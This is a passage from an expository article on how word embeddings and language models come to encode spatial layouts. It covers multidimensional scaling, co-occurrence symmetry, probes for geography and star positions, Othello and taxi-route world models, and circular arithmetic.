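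### From a table of distances to a map

*Classical multidimensional scaling* turns distances into positions. Suppose town X is 3 km from Y and 4 km from Z, and Y is 5 km from Z. The method starts with a table of the squared distances, called D².

```
      X    Y    Z
X     0    9   16
Y     9    0   25
Z    16   25    0
```

It then calculates B = −½JD²J. Multiplying by J on both sides subtracts the mean of each entry's row and column and adds back the mean of the whole table. For X and Y, this gives 9 − 25/3 − 34/3 + 100/9 = 4/9, and multiplying by −½ gives −2/9. The whole of B, in ninths, is:

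```
       X    Y    Z
X     25   −2  −23
Y     −2   52  −50
Z    −23  −50   73
```

Each entry is the *dot product* of two towns' positions, measured from the centre of the three towns. A dot product is what you get by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. The entries are dot products because the squared distance between positions p and q is p·p + q·q − 2p·q. Subtracting the means removes the first two terms, and multiplying by −½ turns −2p·q into p·q.

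The last step uses the *eigenvectors* of B to find coordinates that have these dot products. An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the table, gives the same list scaled by a single factor, its *eigenvalue*. B has eigenvalues of about 12.96, 3.70 and 0. Only two are above zero, so the towns fit on a flat map. The eigenvectors for those two eigenvalues are each scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the square root of their eigenvalue, and each then gives one coordinate for every town. This puts X at (0.66, −1.53), Y at (2.15, 1.07) and Z at (−2.81, 0.46), and the distances between these points are 3, 4 and 5.

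The triangle comes out tilted because the table contains no information about direction. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the triangle doesn't change any of the distances. If the distances are slightly wrong, B usually has more than two non-zero eigenvalues, and keeping only the two largest gives an approximate map.

### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether newspapers contain accurate enough information about the distances between cities to locate them. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together". Using three to five million words from each of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s, they tried to locate 50 large American cities.

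Counting how often two cities are mentioned together is unreliable with so little text, since Memphis and Nashville might never appear in the same paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan instead used latent semantic analysis, which gives two words similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts. They compared the vectors for every pair of cities and fed the results into an iterative form of multidimensional scaling.

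The maps only loosely resembled the real one. The correlation between estimated and real positions was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The method did worst with cities that the papers rarely mentioned. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, and the average of their maps had a correlation of 0.56.

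Newspaper conventions could explain some of the match, because stories often open with a city and its state, which would link Memphis to Nashville through the word "Tennessee". To check, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names appeared within five words of each other in a more varied collection of a trillion words. The correlation was 0.32, so the result doesn't depend entirely on newspapers or on latent semantic analysis.

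The researchers could orient these maps only by comparing them with a real one. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, used the words for directions instead. Using word embeddings in eight languages, they measured how much closer the name of each of 25 European capitals was to "north" than to "south", and to "east" than to "west". Real latitude accounted for about 24% of the variation in the north-south measure, and real longitude for about 10% of the variation in the east-west measure.

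Gatti and colleagues also asked Italian students which of two Italian cities was further north. Real latitudes predicted the students' accuracy better, but the language-based ones predicted their speed slightly better, accounting for 7% of the variation, compared with 5% for the real ones. The same pattern appeared when other students named a city marked on a map. Gatti and colleagues took this as evidence that people can build mental maps partly from language, without a dedicated spatial system. The difference in speed is a weak basis for that conclusion, especially since the students had presumably seen maps of Italy and travelled around it. The result for European capitals is firmer evidence that word statistics contain some information about direction as well as distance.

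### What word embeddings calculate

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of why such layouts appear and what form they take. The theory starts from *co-occurrence statistics*, which record how often pairs of words appear near each other.

Let p(i) be the proportion of words in a text that are word i, and p(i, j) the proportion of nearby pairs that consist of words i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, p(i, j) would equal p(i)p(j). The normalised co-occurrence table, M\*, measures the departure from this:

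M\*(i, j) = [p(i, j) − p(i)p(j)] / ½[p(i, j) + p(i)p(j)]

An entry of zero means that two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance. If they would appear together once per million pairs by chance but do so three times in the text, the entry is (3 − 1) / (½(3 + 1)) = 1. Entries always lie between −2 and 2.

Programs such as word2vec learn an embedding for each word from these statistics alone. To a good approximation, they adjust the vectors until the dot product of any two words' vectors is as close as possible to that pair's entry in M\*. If each vector has d coordinates, the best solution uses the d eigenvectors of M\* with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinates are its entries in those eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

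This is the last step of multidimensional scaling, with M\* in place of B. In effect, word2vec makes a map of its whole vocabulary, usually in hundreds of dimensions, whether or not the words name places.

### Why the months form a circle

For some families of words, M\* depends almost entirely on how far apart two words are on an underlying scale. January appears with March about as often as June with August, because both pairs are two months apart. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. They checked it in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found it held well for months and years.

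In a made-up example with four seasons, the entry in M\* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones.

```
          winter  spring  summer  autumn
winter      1      0.4     0.1     0.4
spring     0.4      1      0.4     0.1
summer     0.1     0.4      1      0.4
autumn     0.4     0.1     0.4      1
```

Multiplying the list (1, 0, −1, 0) by this table gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for winter, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, −0.9 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is 0.9 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9, and (1, −1, 1, −1) is one with eigenvalue 0.3. The fourth eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), can't be used to tell the seasons apart because it gives them all the same coordinate.

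The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9 are the cosines and sines of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. After scaling, they put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), which are equally spaced points on a circle. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.3 adds a third coordinate that alternates between 0.27 and −0.27, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The argument works for any number n of words spaced evenly around a ring. Let C(s) be the table's entry for two words s steps apart, and consider the wave cos(2πkj/n), where j is a word's position and k is the number of times the wave repeats around the ring. Multiplying the wave by the table gives, for each word, the sum of the wave's values at all positions, each weighted by the C(s) for its distance from that word. The positions s steps ahead and behind have the same weight, and their values add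 up to 2cos(2πkj/n)cos(2πks/n). Each pair therefore contributes a multiple of the wave's value at j, and the multiplier is the same for every j. Multiplying by the table therefore only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same reasoning applies to sines.

The eigenvalue is the sum of C(s)cos(2πks/n) over all positions. For the seasons, this gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when k = 1, and 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 when k = 2.

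When co-occurrence falls smoothly with separation, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two coordinates then form a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples. Karkada and colleagues found this pattern for the months in Wikipedia embeddings and in the activations of Google's text-only language model Gemma 2 2B. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" was out of place because it is also a common verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

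### Lines, maps and linear probes

Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. The eigenvectors are still waves, but the curve's two ends change their wavelengths. The slowest wave broadly rises from the earliest years to the latest, and the next peaks in the middle and falls towards both ends. Plotting one against the other gives a bent line. In the Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020, this line has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down there.

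Places on a map vary in two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so the waves no longer have a simple formula. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues made a table in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between two states, and calculated its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map and looked much like the leading patterns in the Wikipedia embeddings and in Gemma. This comparison was mostly visual, and they left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

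The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from these vectors. A linear probe only adds up coordinates with fixed weights, but waves can add up to a straight line. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

With the best weights, one wave leaves 39% of the squared error, two leave 24% and ten leave about 6%. Karkada and colleagues proved a general version of this pattern for evenly spaced words on scales that wrap around. They showed that halving the squared error takes about twice as many coordinates for a single scale, such as time, and four times as many for a map.

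They then fitted a probe to 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on 60 others. The probe improved with more coordinates until it had about as many as there were training years, when it began to fit noise.

A probe can recover a place's latitude from word vectors that a program learned only from which words appear near each other. This is evidence that the vectors for places are arranged spatially, but the program can't plan a route or rotate a map.

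### Why the circle survives missing data

The circle of months does not come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M\* for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. The embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original entries. The paper's abstract describes removing the sentences, but the experiment changed only the table.

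The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" or "hurricane" more often with August. Because December and January appear with many of the same words, their vectors are close together even if the two months never appear together. Latent semantic analysis can place Memphis near Nashville for the same reason.

To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues made a small table of only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again setting the entry for every pair of months to zero. The months still formed a circle. With the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, in place of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order.

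The size of the vectors matters too. With one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, the embeddings could reproduce the zeros exactly. Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words, so the vectors could keep only the strongest patterns in the table, including the seasons. In their mathematical model, the leading seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The pairs of months fill only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words, changing those entries hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

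Geography seems to work similarly. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) measured the similarity between each frequent word's vector and the vectors for place names. For many individual words, this similarity correlated with the places' latitude or longitude (up to 0.45), although none of the words is a coordinate.

### Other symmetries: chords and stars

A ring of months has one kind of symmetry, in which every month moves forward by the same number of steps. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to many other kinds of symmetry. Mathematicians call a collection of moves a *group* if any two moves combine to make another in the collection and every move can be undone. The extended theory holds when applying the same move from a group to two words leaves their entry in M\* unchanged.

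Under that condition, applying a move to an eigenvector produces another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. In the seasons example, moving every season forward by one turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, −1), so both have eigenvalue 0.9. Eigenvectors therefore come in families, and a move turns each member of a family into a combination of members of the same family. The group determines which families are possible through its *irreducible representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to every move so that combining two moves corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. The text affects only which families have the largest eigenvalues and so appear in the embeddings.

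For the months, this gives the same sines and cosines as before. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues compared the predicted and actual vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

The second example was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The moves are *transposition*, which shifts every note by the same number of semitones, and *inversion*, which turns a chord's notes upside down and so swaps major and minor. Perfect symmetry under these moves would make many entries of M\* equal. Averaging the entries within each of these groups reduced 300 separate numbers to 19, and the averages still accounted for 82% of the variation in the table.

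The theory predicts that the major chords form one ring and the minor chords another in the two leading dimensions. Each semitone moves a chord 150° around its ring. A musical fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. Musicians call this arrangement the circle of fifths.

The predicted positions matched the actual ones with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but Storan and colleagues had estimated the symmetric table from the same chorales. A more demanding test used some chorales to predict the embeddings for others. The symmetric table scored 0.89 when estimated from only 12 chorales, while it took about 50 for the original table to do as well.

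These circles are geometrical but not strictly spatial representations, because months and chords are not arranged in physical space. Stars are a better test. Other researchers had found a sphere in language models' activations for 188 stars and constellations, and Storan and colleagues asked whether the theory could explain it.

If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the moves are rotations of a sphere and the eigenvectors are *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The first three are a point's x, y and z coordinates, so plotting them gives a sphere. The next five are combinations such as xy and x² − y², and the seven after that are more complicated. The theory therefore predicts the sphere that the earlier researchers found, and further patterns they had not reported.

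Storan and colleagues re-examined the activations from seven text-only models and found the harmonics in roughly the predicted order in five of them. In Mistral Large 2, the first group of harmonics matched the predictions with a cosine similarity of 0.92 and the second with 0.73, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the objects. The pattern was borderline in a sixth model and very weak in the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The symmetry is far from exact even in Mistral Large 2, where the angle between two objects accounted for only about half of the variation in how similar their activations were.

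They also looked for the sphere in text itself. From 24 old astronomy books, they selected four in which objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together on the page. The four books, which include Garrett Serviss's *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888), contain about 131,000 words in total. Their embeddings matched the sphere with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. In the 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, they found no link between co-occurrence and position in the sky, partly because names such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa" usually refer to something other than a star.

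Storan and colleagues chose the books for having the right kind of statistics, so this result shows that some text carries the layout of the sky, but not that astronomical writing usually does. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2. A large language model's training data could easily have included that much, but it could also have included star catalogues that list coordinates, and the analysis cannot separate the two sources.

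### Where the theory stops

Karkada et al. and Storan et al. proved their results for simple word embeddings. No proof yet covers the activations of language models, which also depend on context. The theory's agreement with Gemma and the sky data is good evidence that similar statistics shape larger models, but other factors also affect their activations. For example, Gemma splits years into separate digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than the theory predicts.

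The theory also applies only to word families with at least approximate symmetry, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families have none. They chose months, chords and stars because the statistics for these were demonstrably close to symmetrical.

A more serious limit for mathematics is that the theory concerns words that appear many times in many contexts. "Oslo" has a place in the embeddings because thousands of writers have mentioned it near other names. A quadrilateral that someone has just described by its four corners has no earlier mentions to learn from. A model may have useful vectors for "square" and "parallel", but it has to work out the new figure's shape from the description.

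When researchers gave a language model a long sequence of words in a single prompt, produced by a random walk between neighbouring points on a grid, the model's activations came to resemble the grid. Karkada and colleagues later suggested that the model may have calculated co-occurrence statistics from the prompt itself. If they are right, a model can learn an unfamiliar layout from repeated examples of which points are neighbours. A geometry problem, however, usually describes its figure only once.

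## Maps found inside language models

Writers mention places and stars in patterns that partly reflect the locations of those places and stars, so a language model trained on their text could learn something like a map. Researchers have looked for such maps in text-only language models, and in smaller networks that learned only from lists of game moves, street directions or coordinates. They can ask separately whether a candidate map's layout matches the real one, whether the model uses the map, and whether the model can apply or transform it to answer a new kind of question. Most studies answer only one or two of these questions.

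### Reading latitude from a place name

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of geography in Meta's Llama 2 models. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. They excluded places that few people look up on Wikipedia.

1. Give the model a name, such as "Los Angeles".
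2. Record the activation for the last token of the name at a given layer. In the largest model, this is a list of 8,192 numbers.
3. Repeat this for every place, and set some of the places aside.
4. Using the other places, find a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the place's latitude. Do the same for longitude.
5. Apply the weights to the places set aside, and compare the predictions with the true coordinates.

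If an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), and the weights for latitude were (10, 4, 5), the probe would predict 20 − 4 + 15 = 31° north. A real probe has thousands of weights, so it could memorise many of the places used to fit it. Gurnee and Tegmark limited this with ridge regression, which minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the activations, Y the coordinates and W the weights. A larger λ penalises large weights more heavily.

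The probes' predictions were scored with R², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average position. Probes on the largest model scored 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for places in the United States and 0.359 for places in New York City. Those on the smallest scored 0.881, 0.799 and 0.219. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible, nonlinear probes barely helped, which suggests that the information is available in a simple, linear form. Asking for the location in the prompt also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the place's name lowered the scores.

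### Does the geometry come from the model or the probe?

A high probe score doesn't prove that the model has a map. Suppose the model recorded only which country each place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. A probe could weight each direction by the latitude and longitude of that country's centre, and so predict that every place lies at the centre of its country. The result would look like a rough world map, but its geometry would come from the coordinates the researchers supplied to train the probe.

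Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving entire countries out when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give an average error of 0.5. In the largest model, the average was 0.071 when the probe was fitted on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it was not. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than chance.

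They called the result weak evidence that the model itself has a spatial layout, because the model might only record which larger region each place belongs to, where these regions cross national borders. They also fitted probes to only the few directions along which the activations varied most. These probes recovered the north-south and east-west order of places more easily than their exact coordinates. We would expect this if the model's layout preserves order but stretches distances.

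The model may also arrange places in a way that latitude and longitude don't capture well. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) examined the American places again with a probe that fits smooth functions of location, without assuming that those two coordinates are the right ones. A flat atlas puts Alaska and Siberia at opposite edges although they are close together, so a globe is sometimes better for judging distances. The blogger jacob_drori, in *there is a globe in your llm*, proposed testing for a globe inside the model by training probes to predict three coordinates, x, y and z, instead of two.

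### A sphere of stars

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found the sphere of stars that Storan and colleagues later tried to explain from word statistics. They tested the models on the names of 188 objects, made up of 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 others such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentioned coordinates, and gave the resulting 4,700 prompts to seven open text-only models with between 32 and 235 billion adjustable numbers.

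At each layer, they kept only the eight directions along which the activations varied most. A linear probe used the activations' values along these directions to predict where each object lay on a sphere of radius 1. They tested the probe on each object after fitting it to the other 187. This probe has far fewer weights than Gurnee and Tegmark's, so it can memorise much less.

In six of the seven models, R² reached 65–85% at the best layers, and the median error fell to 12–21°. A random guess would typically be off by about 90°. Since a typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°, the map usually places an object in the right part of the sky but often in the wrong constellation. The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a much weaker map.

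Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the models had a flat star chart that only resembled a sphere. Astronomers record positions by right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude. Right ascension runs from 0° to 360° and then starts again, so a flat chart puts objects at 1° and 359° at opposite edges even though they are close together in the sky. The researchers measured how much each coordinate of the sphere and of the chart contributed to the distances between activations. They left out declination and the sphere coordinate that almost matches it. The sphere's other two coordinates still contributed strongly, while right ascension contributed nothing. They also found no consistent sign that the map placed nearby stars closer to its centre than distant ones, as a three-dimensional map of space would.

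The map depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. With more general sentences, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", it almost disappeared from the eight main directions and left only a weak trace in the top 32. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also kept the kinds of prompts that gave the best results, so their figures describe favourable conditions. The models may produce this layout mainly when a sentence is about which objects are close together in the sky.

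The map's function is unclear. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions. A map with errors of 12° or more can't be the only source of such accurate answers. The models might instead remember the digits from star catalogues, which would be symbolic knowledge. gpt-oss-120b placed over 70% of these objects within 1° even though its activations contained almost no readable sphere. The study is good evidence that the layout of the activations matches the sky, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't test whether altering the map changes the models' answers.

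### Changing the map to see whether the answer changes

A probe may find information that the model never uses, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons (the small units of calculation inside a network) that were closely aligned with the probe's directions. Switching off one of these in the smallest Llama 2 model made it worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of a sentence about Mount Etna. Fixing another neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. These neurons affect the output, but a neuron can help produce the word "Europe" without being part of a map.

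In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the encoded locations of cities in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the model sentences that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of", and adjusted the city's activation partway through the network so that a probe's estimate of its position would move closer to the true one. The model named the correct country only 0.18 percentage points more often. When they adjusted the activation in the opposite direction, accuracy fell almost to zero.

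Chen and colleagues suggested that the gain was small because the model was already doing about as well as it could. The collapse is harder to interpret, because pushing an activation far outside its normal range can disrupt a model whatever information the activation holds. In a better test, they moved Tokyo's activation towards the location of Buenos Aires. A classifier that read the country from GPT-Neo's final layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan, China and South Korea. We would expect this change if the model used a map, but it was too small to change the classifier's answer from Japan. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, so this test is weaker evidence about GPT-Neo's own predictions.

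Language models may also have directions for spatial relations such as "above" and "left". In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table". If the model arranges these relations spatially, the directions for "above" and "below" should be opposite, and adding the directions for "above" and "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right".

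Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations for "above", "below", "left" and "right" to two dimensions, then added pairs of these vectors to predict the diagonal directions. The sums were within about 6° of the model's own diagonal vectors on average. In a three-dimensional version that included "in front" and "behind", the average gap was about 20°. In the full activation space it was 67–70°, not far from the 90° expected of unrelated vectors, so the close match depends on discarding most of what the activations contain.

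Tehenan and colleagues then added one of the directions to the model's activations and asked where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind", or 74.3% of trials overall. They suggested that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but this doesn't explain the result for "behind". The successes show that these directions affect the output, but adding the direction for "above" might only make the word "above" more likely, without changing where the model represents the object. The evidence would be stronger if the model also correctly answered a question that used a different word, such as which object was lower.

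### Editing an Othello board

Much clearer evidence that a network uses an internal state comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the square chosen at each turn, so a reader has to work out which discs have changed colour.

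Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small network to predict legal moves from records of Othello games. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear ones did badly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked once researchers used these labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes one such probe, which turns an activation of 512 numbers into scores for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each of the 64 squares.

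*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers can also edit the network's board state by adding a vector to the activation, and that the network's predicted moves change to suit the altered board. For example, if a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc, Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. Changing the white disc to black should make that move illegal, unless it traps a disc in another direction. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce predictions that suit the altered board, so the network must be using the board state.

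These experiments are less informative about the layout. The probe reads each square separately, so it doesn't show that neighbouring squares have similar internal states. The network has to take account of which squares lie in a line, but it could do this with a long list of learned rules.

### Learning a city from sentences

Ordinary training text contains coordinates as well as descriptions, which makes it hard to tell where a model's map came from. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, avoided this problem by inventing a city. They scattered 1,024 places with meaningless names over a grid 100 km across and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text-only language model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another.

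Two such sentences can imply a third. If the school is 1.4 km south-east of home and the zoo is 1.4 km north-west of home, the zoo must be 2.8 km north-west of the school. After training on 80% of the pairs of places, the model predicted the rest with average errors of 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. With 40% of the pairs, the errors rose to 2.63% and 5.36%. Even at 40%, the training data linked each place to roughly 400 others, far more than a guidebook would.

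A nonlinear probe fitted to 90% of the places predicted the locations of the rest with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the model was trained. The distances between the model's activations for the places also closely matched the real distances, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This comparison doesn't use a probe, so a probe can't have created the match.

Xia and colleagues also further trained the model to judge whether a place lay inside a given circle or triangle. It was about 97% accurate for places that had not appeared in this further training, so it must have been reusing what it had already learned about their positions. It might have done so by calculation rather than by anything like looking at a map.

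Another version of the model shows that accurate answers don't prove a model has a map. Xia and colleagues trained it only to answer questions about distance and bearing, so the training didn't directly adjust its predictions of the place names. Its average error for unseen distances was only 0.003%, but the probe's estimates of where places were had an average error of 23 km and a rank correlation below 0.1. The model may have stored the layout somewhere the researchers didn't look. They didn't intervene on either version's map, so it isn't clear whether the first version used its map to answer.

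The model also learned from descriptions of the fastest routes. Its training included routes linking each of 200 test places to other parts of the city, but none between two test places. When asked for routes between test places, it gave exactly the fastest one 83.63% of the time. When none of the 200 places had appeared in any training route, it never gave exactly the fastest route, but its routes ended about 10 km from the destination on average. Routes from a model that had not first learned the distances and bearings ended about 50 km away.

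When Xia and colleagues replaced one road in a correct route with another, the model's next choice of road was valid only 11.85% of the time. It recovered more often at junctions where many training routes had turned, which suggests that it had learned the road network in pieces.

### The New York taxi network

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar weaknesses in networks trained on routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route listed labels for the start and destination, then directions such as "N" or "SW". Some networks learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and another learned from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97%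 of the time.

Producing valid turns is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrated this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid choice more than 99% of the time.

They therefore used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the others scored 0.10 or less. Vafa and colleagues then drew the streets implied by the random-walk network's routes, which included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting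 map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips didn't seem to explain the problem.

Detours also made the shortest-route network less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other valid ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network was much more robust, with 97% of its routes still valid when half the turns were random detours.

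Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a much better map in the random-walk network's activations than its routes implied. From these activations, they could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. A linear probe predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988 for intersections that were not in its training data.

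Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network used the taxi's position. They took two intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they edited the activation to put it at the second. In 93% of 200 tests, the network output the turn that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did this without the edit, and did it only 8% of the time when they used vectors for random intersections. Another part of the activations encoded the direction to the destination, and setting this to north or south made the taxi head that way. The network therefore used both the taxi's position and a spatial direction, though they didn't show that it used the latitude and longitude their probe had found.

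The researchers traced the network's errors to losing track of its position. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the activation space. Long rides that were still far from the destination were rare in training, and on these the signal for the current intersection weakened and the signal for another could take over. The network might then choose a turn that was legal at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for matching continuations from 0.52 to 0.69. The matching score was still well below 1, so either the repair was incomplete or the network has other weaknesses.

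Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than 20% of intersections from those networks' activations. The random-walk network had seen many more streets and turns, and Beckmann and colleagues thought the training data mattered most in whether a good map formed.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

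A network may also represent positions without learning the laws that govern how things move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little more to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had already learned this law should have needed few examples. The formulas that best fitted the predictions were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems.

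Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed part of this failure on how the network received coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens started with random embeddings, so the network had to learn from the data that neighbouring intervals were close together, and it only partly did. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters. The network could hardly calculate the force without accurate distances.

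In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned layout followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. Using fewer intervals therefore gives a better layout, but makes each position less precise.

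Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as continuous numbers, so the networks didn't have to learn which values were close together. They also added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Networks given a long stretch of an orbit predicted the next position by fitting an ellipse, much as Kepler had. The networks developed internal representations of the gravitational force only when Liu and colleagues restricted them to the most recent positions.

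## How language models calculate with circles and curves

Word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle, but answering "What month is five months after November?" also requires a calculation. Since 2023, researchers have traced how neural networks do several kinds of arithmetic, and found that the networks represent dates, numbers and character counts on circles and curves. They disagree about how much of the arithmetic depends on these shapes.

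### Adding by turning

On a clock face with the months 30° apart, January is at 30°, November is at 330°, and December is at 360°, which is the same place as 0°. Adding five months to November means turning another 150°, to 480°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 120°, which is April. Mathematicians call this *modular addition*. Using month numbers, 11 + 5 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12.

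A network can store the angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Two formulas then give the coordinates after a combined turn:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

November is (0.87, −0.5) and a turn of five months is (−0.87, 0.5). The first formula gives −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, and the second gives 0.43 + 0.43, or about 0.87. The point (−0.5, 0.87) is at 120°, so the answer is April again. The network only has to multiply, add and subtract, without working out any angles.

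### A small network that learned to rotate

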